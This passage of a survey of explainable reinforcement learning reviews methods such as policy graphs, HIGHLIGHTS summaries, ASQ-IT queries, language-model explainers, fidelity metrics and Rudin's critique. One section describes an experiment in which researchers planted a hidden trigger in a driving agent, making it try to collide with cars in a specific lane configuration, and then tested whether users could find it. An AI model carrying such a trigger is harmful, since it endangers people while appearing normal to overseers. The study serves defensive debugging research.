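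A demonstration of this used an agent that controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction. A broken-down vehicle blocked a lane beyond the range of the agent's sensors, so the agent could not detect the queue behind it. Two decisions later, SPOT recommended that the operator intervene and switch to a different light phase. A feature-attribution method applied to the same decision showed only which inputs had influenced the agent.

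The demonstration is weak evidence that SPOT detected the effects of the accident. The agent decides every 5 seconds, so the accident had happened only 10 seconds earlier, and the tree covered the next 15 seconds. The paper describes two selected decisions from one accident. It doesn't report what SPOT would have advised without the accident, or whether following the advice shortened the waiting times. Tests of SPOT with users are still planned.

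SPOT can also misrepresent some agents. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action has no probabilities to draw from, so SPOT converts its action values into shares with SARFA's formula. At the fork with p = 0.10, the short route gets a share of 73%, so about 27 of the 100 draws would be for the long route, which the agent never takes in this state. SPOT also simulates each action only once per state. The simulated walk along the short route would have a 10% chance of ending in lava. Otherwise, the simulated states would contain no fall, and only the value estimates could reflect the danger.

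### Policy graphs

While the methods so far explain single decisions, a *policy graph* summarises an agent's behaviour across many situations. Topin and Veloso built theirs by grouping similar states. In *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024) instead have people define the groups by choosing a list of simple statements, such as "the pole is falling to the left". They treat all states in which the same statements are true as one node, then run the agent and count how often each action leads from one node to another. These frequencies become the probabilities on the graph's arrows.

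An explanation function can search the graph for all the situations in which an action is likely. Hayes and Shah took a related approach in 2017, which Amitai, Amir and Avni describe in *ASQ-IT*. Users ask when a robot will take a certain action, and the program finds a logical expression that covers most of the matching states and turns it into text.

The statements determine what the graph can show. The cautious agent takes the short route when p is below 0.10. Suppose its graph has one node for all risks below 0.15. If these risks are equally common, the graph shows the agent taking the short route two thirds of the time. A reader would think the agent chooses at random, although its choice is predictable from the risk.

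Researchers can check whether a graph leaves out something important by basing a policy on it and comparing that policy with the original agent. Domènech i Vila and colleagues report such a test in Cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The original agent kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.65% of episodes, and the graph-based policy did so in 78.16%. But the two policies moved the cart quite differently, with a correlation of only 0.26 in average cart movement, so similar success doesn't mean that the graph describes how the agent succeeds. In Overcooked-AI, a two-player cooking game, the researchers found that a graph could reproduce an agent's behaviour only if its statements also described the other player.

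### Summaries of important moments

Instead of describing an agent's behaviour in words or graphs, researchers can show it. An agent may play for hours, so they need a rule for choosing what to show. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), selects states in which the choice of action matters most:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest value, this measure of importance is the same as VIPER's weight. *From Actions to Words* (2025) explains that the algorithm keeps a fixed number of states as the agent plays. When a new state is more important than the least important one in the collection, the algorithm replaces that one with the new state. It also saves the moments before and after each state, so that the user sees a short clip.

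At the fork, the importance is the absolute value of 4 − 30p. Suppose HIGHLIGHTS chooses five clips from forks with risks of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.20. It picks the forks with risks from 0.01 to 0.05, whose importance falls from 3.7 to 2.5. The agent takes the short route in all five, so a viewer would probably conclude that it always does. Importance is lowest near a risk of 0.133, where the agent stops taking the short route.

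A second version of the algorithm reduces this problem. It compares each new state only with the most similar one in the collection, so a less important state can stay if nothing else resembles it. Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' abilities better with HIGHLIGHTS than with simpler summaries, and better still with the second version. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that participants in the study compared three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training.

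But recognising the better player is easier than understanding how it plays. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* argues that large differences in value mostly identify an agent's best performance, and that users also need to see its limitations. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that a high-stakes state isn't necessarily one the agent is trying to reach. The scores also come from the agent's own estimates, so if it wrongly estimates that two actions are equally safe, the state looks unimportant and the summary omits the mistake.

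*I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the difference in value between the best and second-best actions for its baseline summaries. This avoids the problem with VIPER's weight when one action, such as stepping straight into lava, is always terrible. If that action were available at the fork, the original score would barely change between p = 0.10 and p = 0.133 (from 25 to 24), whereas the new score would fall from 1 to 0. The paper's main proposal is to summarise the states in which two agents disagree. Comparing the cautious agent with the optimal one would show only forks with risks between 0.10 and 0.133, which HIGHLIGHTS tends to omit.

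### Letting users search for behaviour

A summary still shows what its designers considered important. With ASQ-IT, users describe the behaviour they want to see and receive matching clips. In the main example, a car drives on a simulated motorway, and a user can select from menus to request clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4, and stays behind another vehicle throughout. The menus for this task allow 30,000 queries.

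Amitai and colleagues first let people write queries in their own words, but these were often too vague, such as "The Frog can jump longer" for an agent that plays Frogger. People instead build queries from menus, which produce formulas in *temporal logic*, a language for describing how statements change over time with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An expert defines the statements, such as "in lane 1", and a program checks which are true in each frame of the recordings. The search then goes forward through a recording until it finds a frame where a matching clip could end, and backward from there to find where the clip begins.

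Laypeople could use the system after about ten minutes of training. On four of the six test questions, about 90% of the participants matched the query to the right clip or description. Most errors came from misunderstanding the constraints or mixing up "behind" and "in front of".

In a second study, the researchers planted a fault in an agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car in the lane directly below it on the screen, and from then on it tried to collide with other cars. Thirteen graduate students tried to find out what triggered the change, eight using ASQ-IT and five watching clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS. Four of the ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the HIGHLIGHTS users.

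The groups were too small for a firm conclusion. After both groups had seen the same two clips of the fault, the HIGHLIGHTS users made better first guesses, averaging 2.0 out of 3 compared with 1.0 for the ASQ-IT users. The HIGHLIGHTS average then fell to 1.4, while the ASQ-IT average rose to 1.9. Several HIGHLIGHTS users complained that they couldn't find clips that would refute their ideas. An ASQ-IT user who suspects lane 2 can search for clips of the car in lane 2 with no other car beside it.

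ASQ-IT needs no access to the agent's network or action values, but it can find only behaviour that someone has recorded. One participant asked for a difficult manoeuvre to see whether the agent would crash, and the researchers had to explain that the system only retrieves clips where the manoeuvre succeeded. If a search finds nothing, the agent may be unable to do what the user described, or the situation may never have come up.

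## Can a language model write the explanation?

The explanation functions described so far return numbers, conditions, graphs or clips, so users need to know which function fits their question and how to read the result. With a language model, both the question and the answer can be in ordinary words. Either another method computes the reasons for the agent's action and the language model only puts them into words, or the language model infers the reasons itself.

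Suppose a user asks why the optimal agent takes the short route at p = 0.10. A language model that only words the explanation receives the split action values and writes that the route saves 4 points in steps, which outweighs an expected loss of 3 points. A language model that also infers the reason receives a description of the fork and the agent's choice, and writes that the agent accepts a small risk to save time. Both answers are plausible, but the model could also give the second answer for an agent that ignores the risk and follows grey floors. Neither approach uses the internal activity of the agent's network, unlike methods that translate that activity into text.

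### From a question to a tool and back

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to turn a question such as "When will you take the short route?" into a database query, which retrieves the matching states from the agent's records. An ordinary program then replaces the numbers in these states with levels such as "low" and "high", groups similar states, and keeps the conditions that the common states in each group share. A template turns these conditions into a sentence. The researchers also tried three language models for this last step, but the models left out some information and made errors.

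In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the answer as well. Their system assigns five roles to GPT-4.1, each with its own instructions. The coordinator receives the question and selects a tool. If the tool needs new code, the coder writes it and the evaluator checks whether the result matches the user's request. If the code crashes or fails this check, the debugger suggests a fix and the coder tries again. The explainer then receives the tool's output, including charts, and writes a short answer.

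Kim and colleagues tested the system on an agent that controls four connected water tanks. The agent sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at target levels, but the pumps affect several tanks, so correcting one level can disturb the other.

| Question | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| Which variable influenced the action most? | Estimates Shapley values |
| What is the agent trying to achieve in the long run? | Simulates the future and splits the reward by type and time |
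| Why not set pump 1 to 2.5 volts? | Simulates the agent with that voltage |
| Why not act more conservatively? | Simulates smoother changes in voltage |
| Why not use an on-off controller? | Simulates a controller written by the coder |

For the question about acting conservatively, the tool computes new voltages a′ from the agent's original voltages a:

a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁)

The coordinator translates "conservative" into an α below 1 and "aggressive" into an α above 1. If the agent raises the voltage from 2 to 5 and keeps it there, an α of 0.3 gives 2.9 in the first step and 3.53 in the second. This treats "conservative" only as making smaller voltage changes. An operator who uses the word to mean keeping the tanks well below overflowing would get an answer to a question they didn't ask.

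The researchers wrote 90 test questions and ran them ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the right tool 97.5% of the time when its instructions included examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tested, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Many of the errors involved questions that more than one tool could answer, such as a request to "keep the same action". Real users may be harder to understand, as Amitai and colleagues found when they let people write their own queries for ASQ-IT. For ten questions that required a new controller, the debugger reduced the number of both attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error.

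These tests cover the steps leading up to the tool's use. Kim and colleagues judged the finished answers only by examining examples, some of which go beyond the tool's output. In one, the error in tank 2's level has the largest influence on pump 1, with a Shapley value of +5.8. The answer adds that the agent is adjusting the pump to correct this error. Shapley values measure influence and can't establish a purpose, so the explainer was already reasoning about the agent.

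In another example, the level in tank 1 at first moves away from its target, and the user asks about taking the opposite action to the agent's to limit this. According to the printed answer, the opposite action amplifies the effect and destabilises both tanks. But in the simulation, as Kim and colleagues describe it, the opposite action immediately reduces the effect in tank 1 while amplifying it in tank 2. The answer is right that the opposite action is worse overall, but it appears to be wrong about tank 1, which the user asked about.

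### Reasoning from a decision path

*Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether several language models could predict an agent's next action from its recent states, actions and rewards. Accuracy exceeded 75% in MountainCar, where guessing would give 33%, but was lower in more complex tasks. A longer record usually improved the predictions up to a point, after which it could make them worse. The models' prior beliefs about optimal behaviour also interfered with their predictions.

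In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead give the language model a model of the policy. They use DAgger to distil the agent into a decision tree, then trace the path through the tree to the action it gives in the current state. They include the conditions along this path in the language model's instructions, along with a description of the task and a few sample explanations. The language model then infers what the agent is probably trying to do.

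Their main test was a simulated rescue mission in a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims, who may be hidden under the rubble. Agents with a "rescue" strategy deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, while "search" agents explore every room first. A third kind moves in a fixed pattern and ignores everything else. For the first two strategies, the researchers selected ambiguous states, in which both strategies lead to the same action now but different actions next. The table shows how often GPT-4's explanations identified the strategy.

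| Agent's strategy | With decision path | With sample states and actions | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous states | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous states | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed pattern | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 usually described the agent as rescuing people, because that was the obvious purpose of the task. The path for a searching agent contains conditions about unexplored rooms and none about rubble, which indicates the right strategy. The path gives less information about where the agent is going, and in the ambiguous search states only 35% of the explanations identified the specific room or object it was heading for.

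The path also reduced invented content. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), an earlier account of the work, reports invented facts or faulty reasoning in 0% to 15% of explanations based on paths, depending on the type of state. The range was 12% to 60% when GPT-4 had no record of the agent's behaviour. Giving GPT-4 sample states and actions sometimes led to more invention than giving it no record, apparently because it was more cautious when it had less information.

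In a study with 29 participants, people predicted the agent's next action better with path-based explanations than with sample-based ones, a plain template of the path, or no explanation. But they could not reliably detect invented content, and they did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to the sample-based ones. Some noticed that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of another agent. This is a reason to be cautious about preference ratings in other studies. For example, *From Actions to Words* reports that 75.5% of participants preferred a language model's summaries of a policy to explanations based on demonstrations, but this doesn't show that the summaries were accurate.

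The agents in the tests of GPT-4's accuracy followed hand-written rules, so Zhang and colleagues could check the explanations against the true strategy. But such rules are probably easier to capture in a tree than a trained network's policy is. Any error in the tree also carries over to the explanation. For example, if the tree splits on the risk when the agent follows the floor colour, the explanation will give the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that an explanation gives the agent's actual reasons.

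### Checking language models against exact answers

An explanation can also be wrong about the environment. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) used the *model checker* Storm to test language models for such errors. A model checker is a program that computes exact probabilities from a complete formal description of an environment. For every state, Storm calculates the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal, both overall and after each possible first action.

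At the fork with p = 0.10, these probabilities are 0.9 for the short route and 1 for the long one. The long route is better by this measure, which ignores the number of steps, but the optimal agent takes the short one. A second calculation gives the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state.

The researchers used the results to grade language models' answers to ten types of question. The models had to estimate the probability of success, name the best or worst action, rank all actions, and decide which of two states was more promising or safer. They also had to say whether a set of states contained a *dead end*, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. The other three types concerned *bottlenecks*, states that every successful run must pass through.

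For each type of question, Gross and Spieker planned to use the 20 most difficult cases. For questions about the best action, difficulty was the share of available actions that were not optimal, so a state with one optimal action out of four scored 0.75. For questions comparing two states, difficulty was higher when their probabilities were closer. Selecting difficult cases instead of random ones had only a modest effect, lowering scores in 34% of comparisons and raising them in 28%.

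The table shows the average scores in the seven environments, where 1 is perfect. All three models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters.

| Environment | Qwen3.5 (reasoning model) | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Wolf-Goat-Cabbage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Water Jug | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
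| Transporter | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Stock Market | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Job Shop | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Dam | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| **Average** | **0.85** | **0.70** | **0.43** | **0.51** |

Gross and Spieker describe these scores as the share of cases passed. By that description, the reasoning model passes 85%, the mid-size model 70%, and the smallest model fewer than random guessing would. But some types of question seem to allow partial credit. In Frozen Lake, random answers score 0.48 on estimating the probability of success, even though a random number would almost never match the exact value.

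The smallest model's below-random score also depends on very few cases. In four environments, every model and the random baseline scored either 0 or 1 on each of the two comparisons between states. Random answers to 20 questions would almost never produce such scores, so these comparisons probably contained only one or two cases each. Without them, Gemma 3 1B's score rises to 0.50 and the random baseline falls to 0.47, while the two larger models hardly change, at 0.83 and 0.72.

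Qwen3.5 did best on Wolf-Goat-Cabbage and Water Jug. It may have remembered the solutions to these classic puzzles, but they also involve no chance, which makes them easier to work out. In Job Shop, a scheduling task with uncertain job durations, Qwen3.5 scored 0.25 on naming the best action, slightly below random guessing. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, varies the description of the environment, among other things, when language models explain agents' failures.

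A language model that works out an explanation by itself needs to pass such tests, because the explanation will usually contain claims of this kind, such as that another action would have led to a dead end. One mistake can make the whole explanation wrong. If each claim has an 85% chance of being right and errors are independent, an explanation with three claims is fully correct only 61% of the time. A language model that only words the explanation can instead get these facts from a simulator or a model checker.

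But passing is not enough, because the questions are about the best possible behaviour, not the agent's own. At the fork with p = 0.12, the short route is worth 3.4 points and the long one 3, yet the cautious agent takes the long route. A language model could calculate both values correctly and still be unable to explain why the agent made that choice.

Gross and Spieker warn that their results may not transfer to proprietary models or larger tasks, and that rewording the descriptions could change the scores.

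### Reasons that were not causes

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) tested whether language models could identify the causes of a simulated robot's decisions. The robot followed a *behaviour tree*, a control program that arranges checks and actions in a tree and runs them in a set order. Designers had written the tree by hand, so its full logic was known. The robot showed a user a sequence of items to repeat from memory, then decided whether to continue, repeat the sequence or stop.

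The researchers first ran the program with a typical user. They then changed one of the user's attributes, such as attention or frustration, and asked why the robot's behaviour had changed. Their own method builds a causal graph from the behaviour tree and a model of the user, then searches for variables that, if different, would have changed the decision. The robot behaved differently in 196 of 200 runs, and the method included the changed attribute among its reasons every time.

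Two language models received the same information, including the structure of the tree and a log of the run. DeepSeek-R1, with 32 billion parameters, found the changed attribute in 45% of its explanations when asked for one reason and 53% when asked for several. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, found it in 6% and 20%. Phi-4 also named variables that did not exist, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", in 188 runs with one set of instructions and 161 with the other.

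The causal method could find the changed attribute more easily because it returned about 10 explanations on average and up to 37. Love and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the language models' reasons were among all the valid causes. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 59% when it had to give one reason and 53% when it could give several. Even when the models named a real cause, they often gave the wrong value for it.

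The causal method had an advantage because it ran the robot's actual decision functions, while the language models had to reason from a description. Love and colleagues also point out that a single long prompt is probably not the best way to use a language model, and that dividing the work among several specialised models might improve the results. They recommend using the causal method to find causes, and language models to turn users' questions into formal queries and the results into ordinary language.

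## How can one check that an explanation is true of the agent?

Love and colleagues could judge whether explanations of their robot were correct because people had written its program by hand. A trained network has no hand-written program to check against, so researchers have to test an explanation against the agent's behaviour or its internal activity. They usually test fidelity first.

### What fidelity misses

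Suppose a surrogate for the optimal agent takes the short route whenever p is at most 0.2. The agent switches to the long route at 0.133, so the surrogate is wrong only between 0.133 and 0.2. If 2% of the forks the agent visits lie in that range, the surrogate's fidelity is 98%. On an even grid of risks from 0 to 1, its fidelity is 93%. In a region where every fork has p = 0.18, the surrogate is always wrong, and each error loses 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 points.

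The choice of test states matters as much as the choice of surrogate. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measures fidelity on a grid of the whole state space where this is practical, and otherwise on a separate set of states.

Qian and colleagues call their surrogates "behaviorally consistent" because the surrogates learn only from the agent's own actions, but one of their LunarLander trees chose a different action from its agent in 22% of states.

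A surrogate can also have high fidelity and still perform much worse than the network. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) showed this with networks that make predictions rather than choose actions. One network explained 87% of the variation in people's medical insurance costs, and a linear formula fitted to the same data explained 78%. A second linear formula, fitted to the network's predictions, captured 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in the true costs, which was less than the formula fitted directly to the data.

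### Which test supports which claim?

The table applies five tests to the surrogate that takes the short route up to 0.2.

| Test | Result at the fork | Claim a good result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | 98% of visited forks | The surrogate predicts the agent's choices in similar states |
| Return of the surrogate | At most 0.04 points lower on average | The surrogate can replace the agent in this environment |
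| Value-weighted error | 0.2 points at p = 0.14, 1.4 at p = 0.18 | The surrogate's mistakes are cheap |
| Agreement out of distribution | 0% where every fork has p = 0.18 | The surrogate predicts the agent's choices in unfamiliar states |
| Prediction of an intervention | Wrong if someone sets the agent's risk activation to 0.18 | The explanation identifies what the choice depends on |

Two controllers can earn the same return while behaving differently. The student project *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) distilled a network that balances a pole on a cart into a decision tree. Every step with the pole upright earns 1 point, and both controllers earned the maximum of 1,000 in every test episode. The network applied smooth forces and held the pole nearly still, but the tree kept reversing the force, so the pole swung back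 and forth. This would cause wear on a real machine.

When actions are continuous, a surrogate almost never matches the agent exactly. *ORCAID* (2026), which learns rules for such agents, therefore reports the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the agent's actions separately from the ratio of their returns. It also uses the rules to look for weaknesses in the agent. The researchers mirror a rule to cover the symmetric situation and make the agent follow it there. If the return rises, the agent was handling that situation badly.

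Value-weighted error measures how much return the surrogate's chosen action loses, according to the agent's own action values:

maxₐ Q(s,a) − Q(s, surrogate's action)

VIPER's weight uses the worst possible action instead, so it can overstate the harm. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) explains why the cost of errors matters over a long episode. If a surrogate errs with probability ε in the agent's states, its total cost over T steps can exceed the agent's by up to T²ε, because one error can spoil every later step. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 10. If researchers know the errors' average long-term cost per step, εₗ, the limit is Tεₗ. If each error adds 2 to the long-term cost, εₗ is 0.002 and the limit falls to 0.2.

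None of these three tests covers unfamiliar states. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small language models to close nested brackets, then simplified the part that finds the matching opening bracket. With only four dimensions left in that part, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed. Another simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A simplified model can therefore make a network look worse or better at generalising than it is.

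An intervention tests the explanation more directly. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a common version, in which researchers remove the features or states identified as critical in the explanation and measure how far the agent's performance falls. A larger fall counts as higher fidelity. But this test cannot detect anything that changes behaviour without changing the return, like the road sign at Beechey and colleagues' junction. A more demanding test is to predict a specific change, as researchers did with the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun and the path channels in Sokoban.

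The position paper *Position* (2026) recommends testing the agent in situations where the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. At the fork, such a test would combine a grey floor with a high risk. If the agent takes the long route, it isn't just following the floor colour.

Researchers also disagree about what a successful intervention shows. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned of "interpretability illusions", in which an edit to a network's activity changes the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion would also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the intervention method.

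### Learning logical rules from behaviour

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, summarise agents as logical rules and propose four metrics for them. They learn the rules in four steps:

1. Choose a vocabulary of facts, such as "there is a requested shelf one square to the north".
2. Translate every recorded state into these facts.
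3. Turn each recorded step into an example, in which the facts should imply the action the agent took and none of the others.
4. Have a program called ILASP search for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

For the optimal agent at the fork, with risks in whole percentages, ILASP could return "short if the risk is at most 13" and "long if the risk is at least 14". But because ILASP searches for the shortest rules, it can also return rules that misdescribe the agent. If low-risk paths always have a grey floor and the vocabulary includes floor colour, "short if the floor is grey" fits equally well and is shorter, because it needs no threshold. ILASP would therefore choose it even if the agent used only the risk.

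The *activation rate* of an action is the share of steps where the rules imply that action, out of all the steps where the agent takes it. Suppose the agent takes the long route at 10% of forks and the rules wrongly imply the short route at 2% of forks. The activation rate is then 100% for the short route and 80% for the long one. The metric does not count actions that the rules wrongly imply, so rules that implied every action in every state would score 100% for every action.

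*Feature coverage* is the share of the rules' conditions that mention a given feature. In the grey-floor rule, coverage is 100% for the floor and zero for the risk, regardless of which one the agent uses.

The other two metrics compare two sets of rules. *Syntactic distance* is based on how many rules they share word for word:

1 − (number of shared rules) / (number of different rules in both sets together)

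*Semantic distance* applies the same formula to the actions that the two rule sets imply in each state, and averages the result over many states. The cautious agent's rules would have thresholds of 9 and 10 instead of 13 and 14. None of them matches a rule of the optimal agent, so the syntactic distance is 1. But the two rule sets imply different actions at only four of the twenty risks from 0.01 to 0.20, so the semantic distance is 0.2.

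### Results from traffic, a warehouse and a chase

In the Intersection task, a car crosses a junction among other vehicles by slowing down, speeding up or keeping its speed. The rules depended mainly on the distance to other vehicles and on whether they were crossing. They captured slowing down and speeding up well, but keeping speed less well, probably because the car keeps its speed in many different situations. Both measures of distance from the final rules shrank during training. It is unclear how opaque the agent was, because the text describes it as a neural network while the captions describe it as a simple tabular agent.

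In the warehouse task, two agents carry requested shelves to a delivery point, and each sees only the squares around it. Under one rule, an agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north. The overall activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30%. Most of the increase came from loading shelves, while the rates for moving and turning hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues suggest that loading is easier to capture because an agent has no other way to achieve the same result, whereas three left turns can replace a right turn.

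A peak of 30% is low for an explanation of a policy, so the rules probably miss most of what the agents do, though they may look sensible. The figure is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines the overall rate as the sum of the rates for the separate actions, a sum that could exceed 100%.

The researchers also scrambled one kind of fact at a time, such as what the agent was carrying. The activation rate fell most when they scrambled facts about the agent's load and the requested shelves, and least when they scrambled facts about the other agent. They then tested the rules on recordings from harder warehouses with fewer requested shelves or more space. The rates generally fell, but the rules still covered loading well. This tests agreement out of distribution if the same trained agents produced the new recordings, but if other agents did, it instead tests whether the rules transfer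 to them.

In the third task, two defenders try to keep an adversary away from a goal. The goal is one of two landmarks, and only the defenders know which. The activation rates for the adversary's moves up and down fell to zero during training because the adversary had almost stopped making them. The semantic distance between the two defenders was nearly as large as that between a defender and the adversary. Veronese and colleagues think the defenders divided the landmarks between themselves, a division that the shared return would not have shown.

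In this task, scrambling the facts had little effect on the activation rate. The researchers conclude that all the features are equally important. But the rules may simply be so loose that they apply whatever the facts are. Under one rule, for example, a defender moves left if the goal is to the west and at most 15 away, on a scale that ends at 20.

In the warehouse and adversary tasks, the distances kept changing after the return had levelled off, so the agents may still have been changing their strategies. However, rules that cover only part of an agent's behaviour can change even when the agent doesn't. Of the four metrics, only the activation rate compares the rules with the agent, and the other three are informative about the agent only where this rate is high.

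### Matching actions or matching rewards?

All of these tests measure whether an explanation reproduces the agent's actions or what those actions lead to. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that matching actions explains the network's calculation and not the agent's pursuit of reward. In one of their examples, a car avoids the same collision whether it steers left by 0.12 or 0.15, so a method that tries to reproduce the exact number may highlight irrelevant details. In another, an agent may move right either to catch one ball or to dodge another, and a method that matches actions gives the same explanation for both because the action is the same.

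Their alternative looks for the parts of an image that preserve the reward. A second network produces a mask m, with a value from 0 to 1 for every pixel, and the agent chooses an action from the masked image. The environment then returns the reward r for the agent's original action and r′ for the action chosen from the masked image. Training maximises

−D(r, r′) − α‖m‖₁

where D is the difference between the rewards and the second term keeps the mask small. The researchers can't calculate how a small change in the mask would affect the reward, because the environment doesn't reveal its reward function. They therefore train the mask by reinforcement learning as well.

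The researchers compared the two principles in Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards speed and staying on the right side of the lane. Matching the agent's actions highlighted the white lines on both sides of the road and the yellow line in the middle. Matching its rewards mostly highlighted the white line on the right. When they removed the yellow line, the agent drove about as well as before. Removing the left line made it drive slightly worse, and removing the right line made it drive much worse.

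This is good evidence that the agent's performance depends on the right line, but weaker evidence that the agent ignores the yellow one, which might still affect exactly how it steers. Yang and colleagues also trained an agent on roads without a yellow line, and matching actions still highlighted the yellow line. They consider this proof of an error, but a network can respond to things it never saw in training, so the line might have influenced that agent too.

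Matching rewards can also miss what matters to the agent. At the fork, both routes earn −1 on the first step, so comparing only immediate rewards would suggest that nothing in the state matters. The comparison must cover at least three steps to include the effect of the lava, and Yang and colleagues offer a version that covers several. The method also uses the environment's reward, which may not be the agent's objective. For a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, it would look for what preserves the coin reward, although the agent is pursuing something else.

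Yang and colleagues accept that matching actions helps users predict what the agent will do. They see matching rewards as a complementary way to find the features the agent needs to perform well.

### Should people explain opaque models at all?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should use models that are interpretable from the start. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, so if the model is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and users can't tell which.

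Rudin adds that even an explanation that agrees almost perfectly with a model can use the wrong features. She gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

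Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the researchers gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin's proposed policy, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates it, would ban black boxes from decisions that deeply affect lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

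The main reply is that the agents already in use are opaque. Building a new, readable agent doesn't explain why the old one crashed a car last week. Yang and colleagues similarly note that methods for building attention maps into an agent usually require retraining, so they don't work for an agent that has already been trained.

Rudin also limits the claim about accuracy to data with meaningful features, and concedes that some applications might need a black box. In reinforcement learning, the evidence is mixed. Qian and colleagues' trees earned almost the same return as their agents in Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, which supports Rudin, although an opaque image network still supplied the trees' inputs. In BipedalWalker, Deproost and colleagues' formulas earned over a quarter less return than the agent.

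Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates that stand in for a whole model. A narrower claim, such as "the colour of the floor doesn't affect the route", can be completely true even though it couldn't replace the network. Rudin's case is strong for high-stakes decisions based on a few meaningful variables, but narrow claims that researchers can test are a reasonable alternative for an existing agent that acts on images.

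### Same behaviour, different mechanism

Rudin's COMPAS example illustrates a general problem. Training rewards an agent for its actions in the states it encounters, so any two calculations that produce the same actions in those states result in the same reward.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate the same optimal taxi driver, starting each from different random weights. They computed every state that each network could reach and the probability of every transition. The results were identical for 82 networks, which visited the same states, took the same actions, and always completed five jobs before running out of fuel.

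The researchers then ranked the ten input features by how strongly small changes in them affected each network's output. Some networks were more sensitive to fuel than to the taxi's horizontal position, and others were the reverse. Only 21 of the 82 seem to share their exact ranking with another network. The researchers conclude that explanations "become underdetermined", since different explanations are equally valid for the same behaviour.

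These rankings may exaggerate the differences, though. The published ones all have the same five features at the top. The first is always a flag called "done", which presumably changes only when the task ends and so can't explain any earlier choice. The rankings also average over all the states in the training data, including states the taxi never reaches, so they show what each network is sensitive to, but not necessarily what it relies on while driving.

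The networks did perform differently on a harder task, which required them to complete more than five jobs. The table shows how likely five of the networks were to finish it.

| Network | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 94% | 0% |

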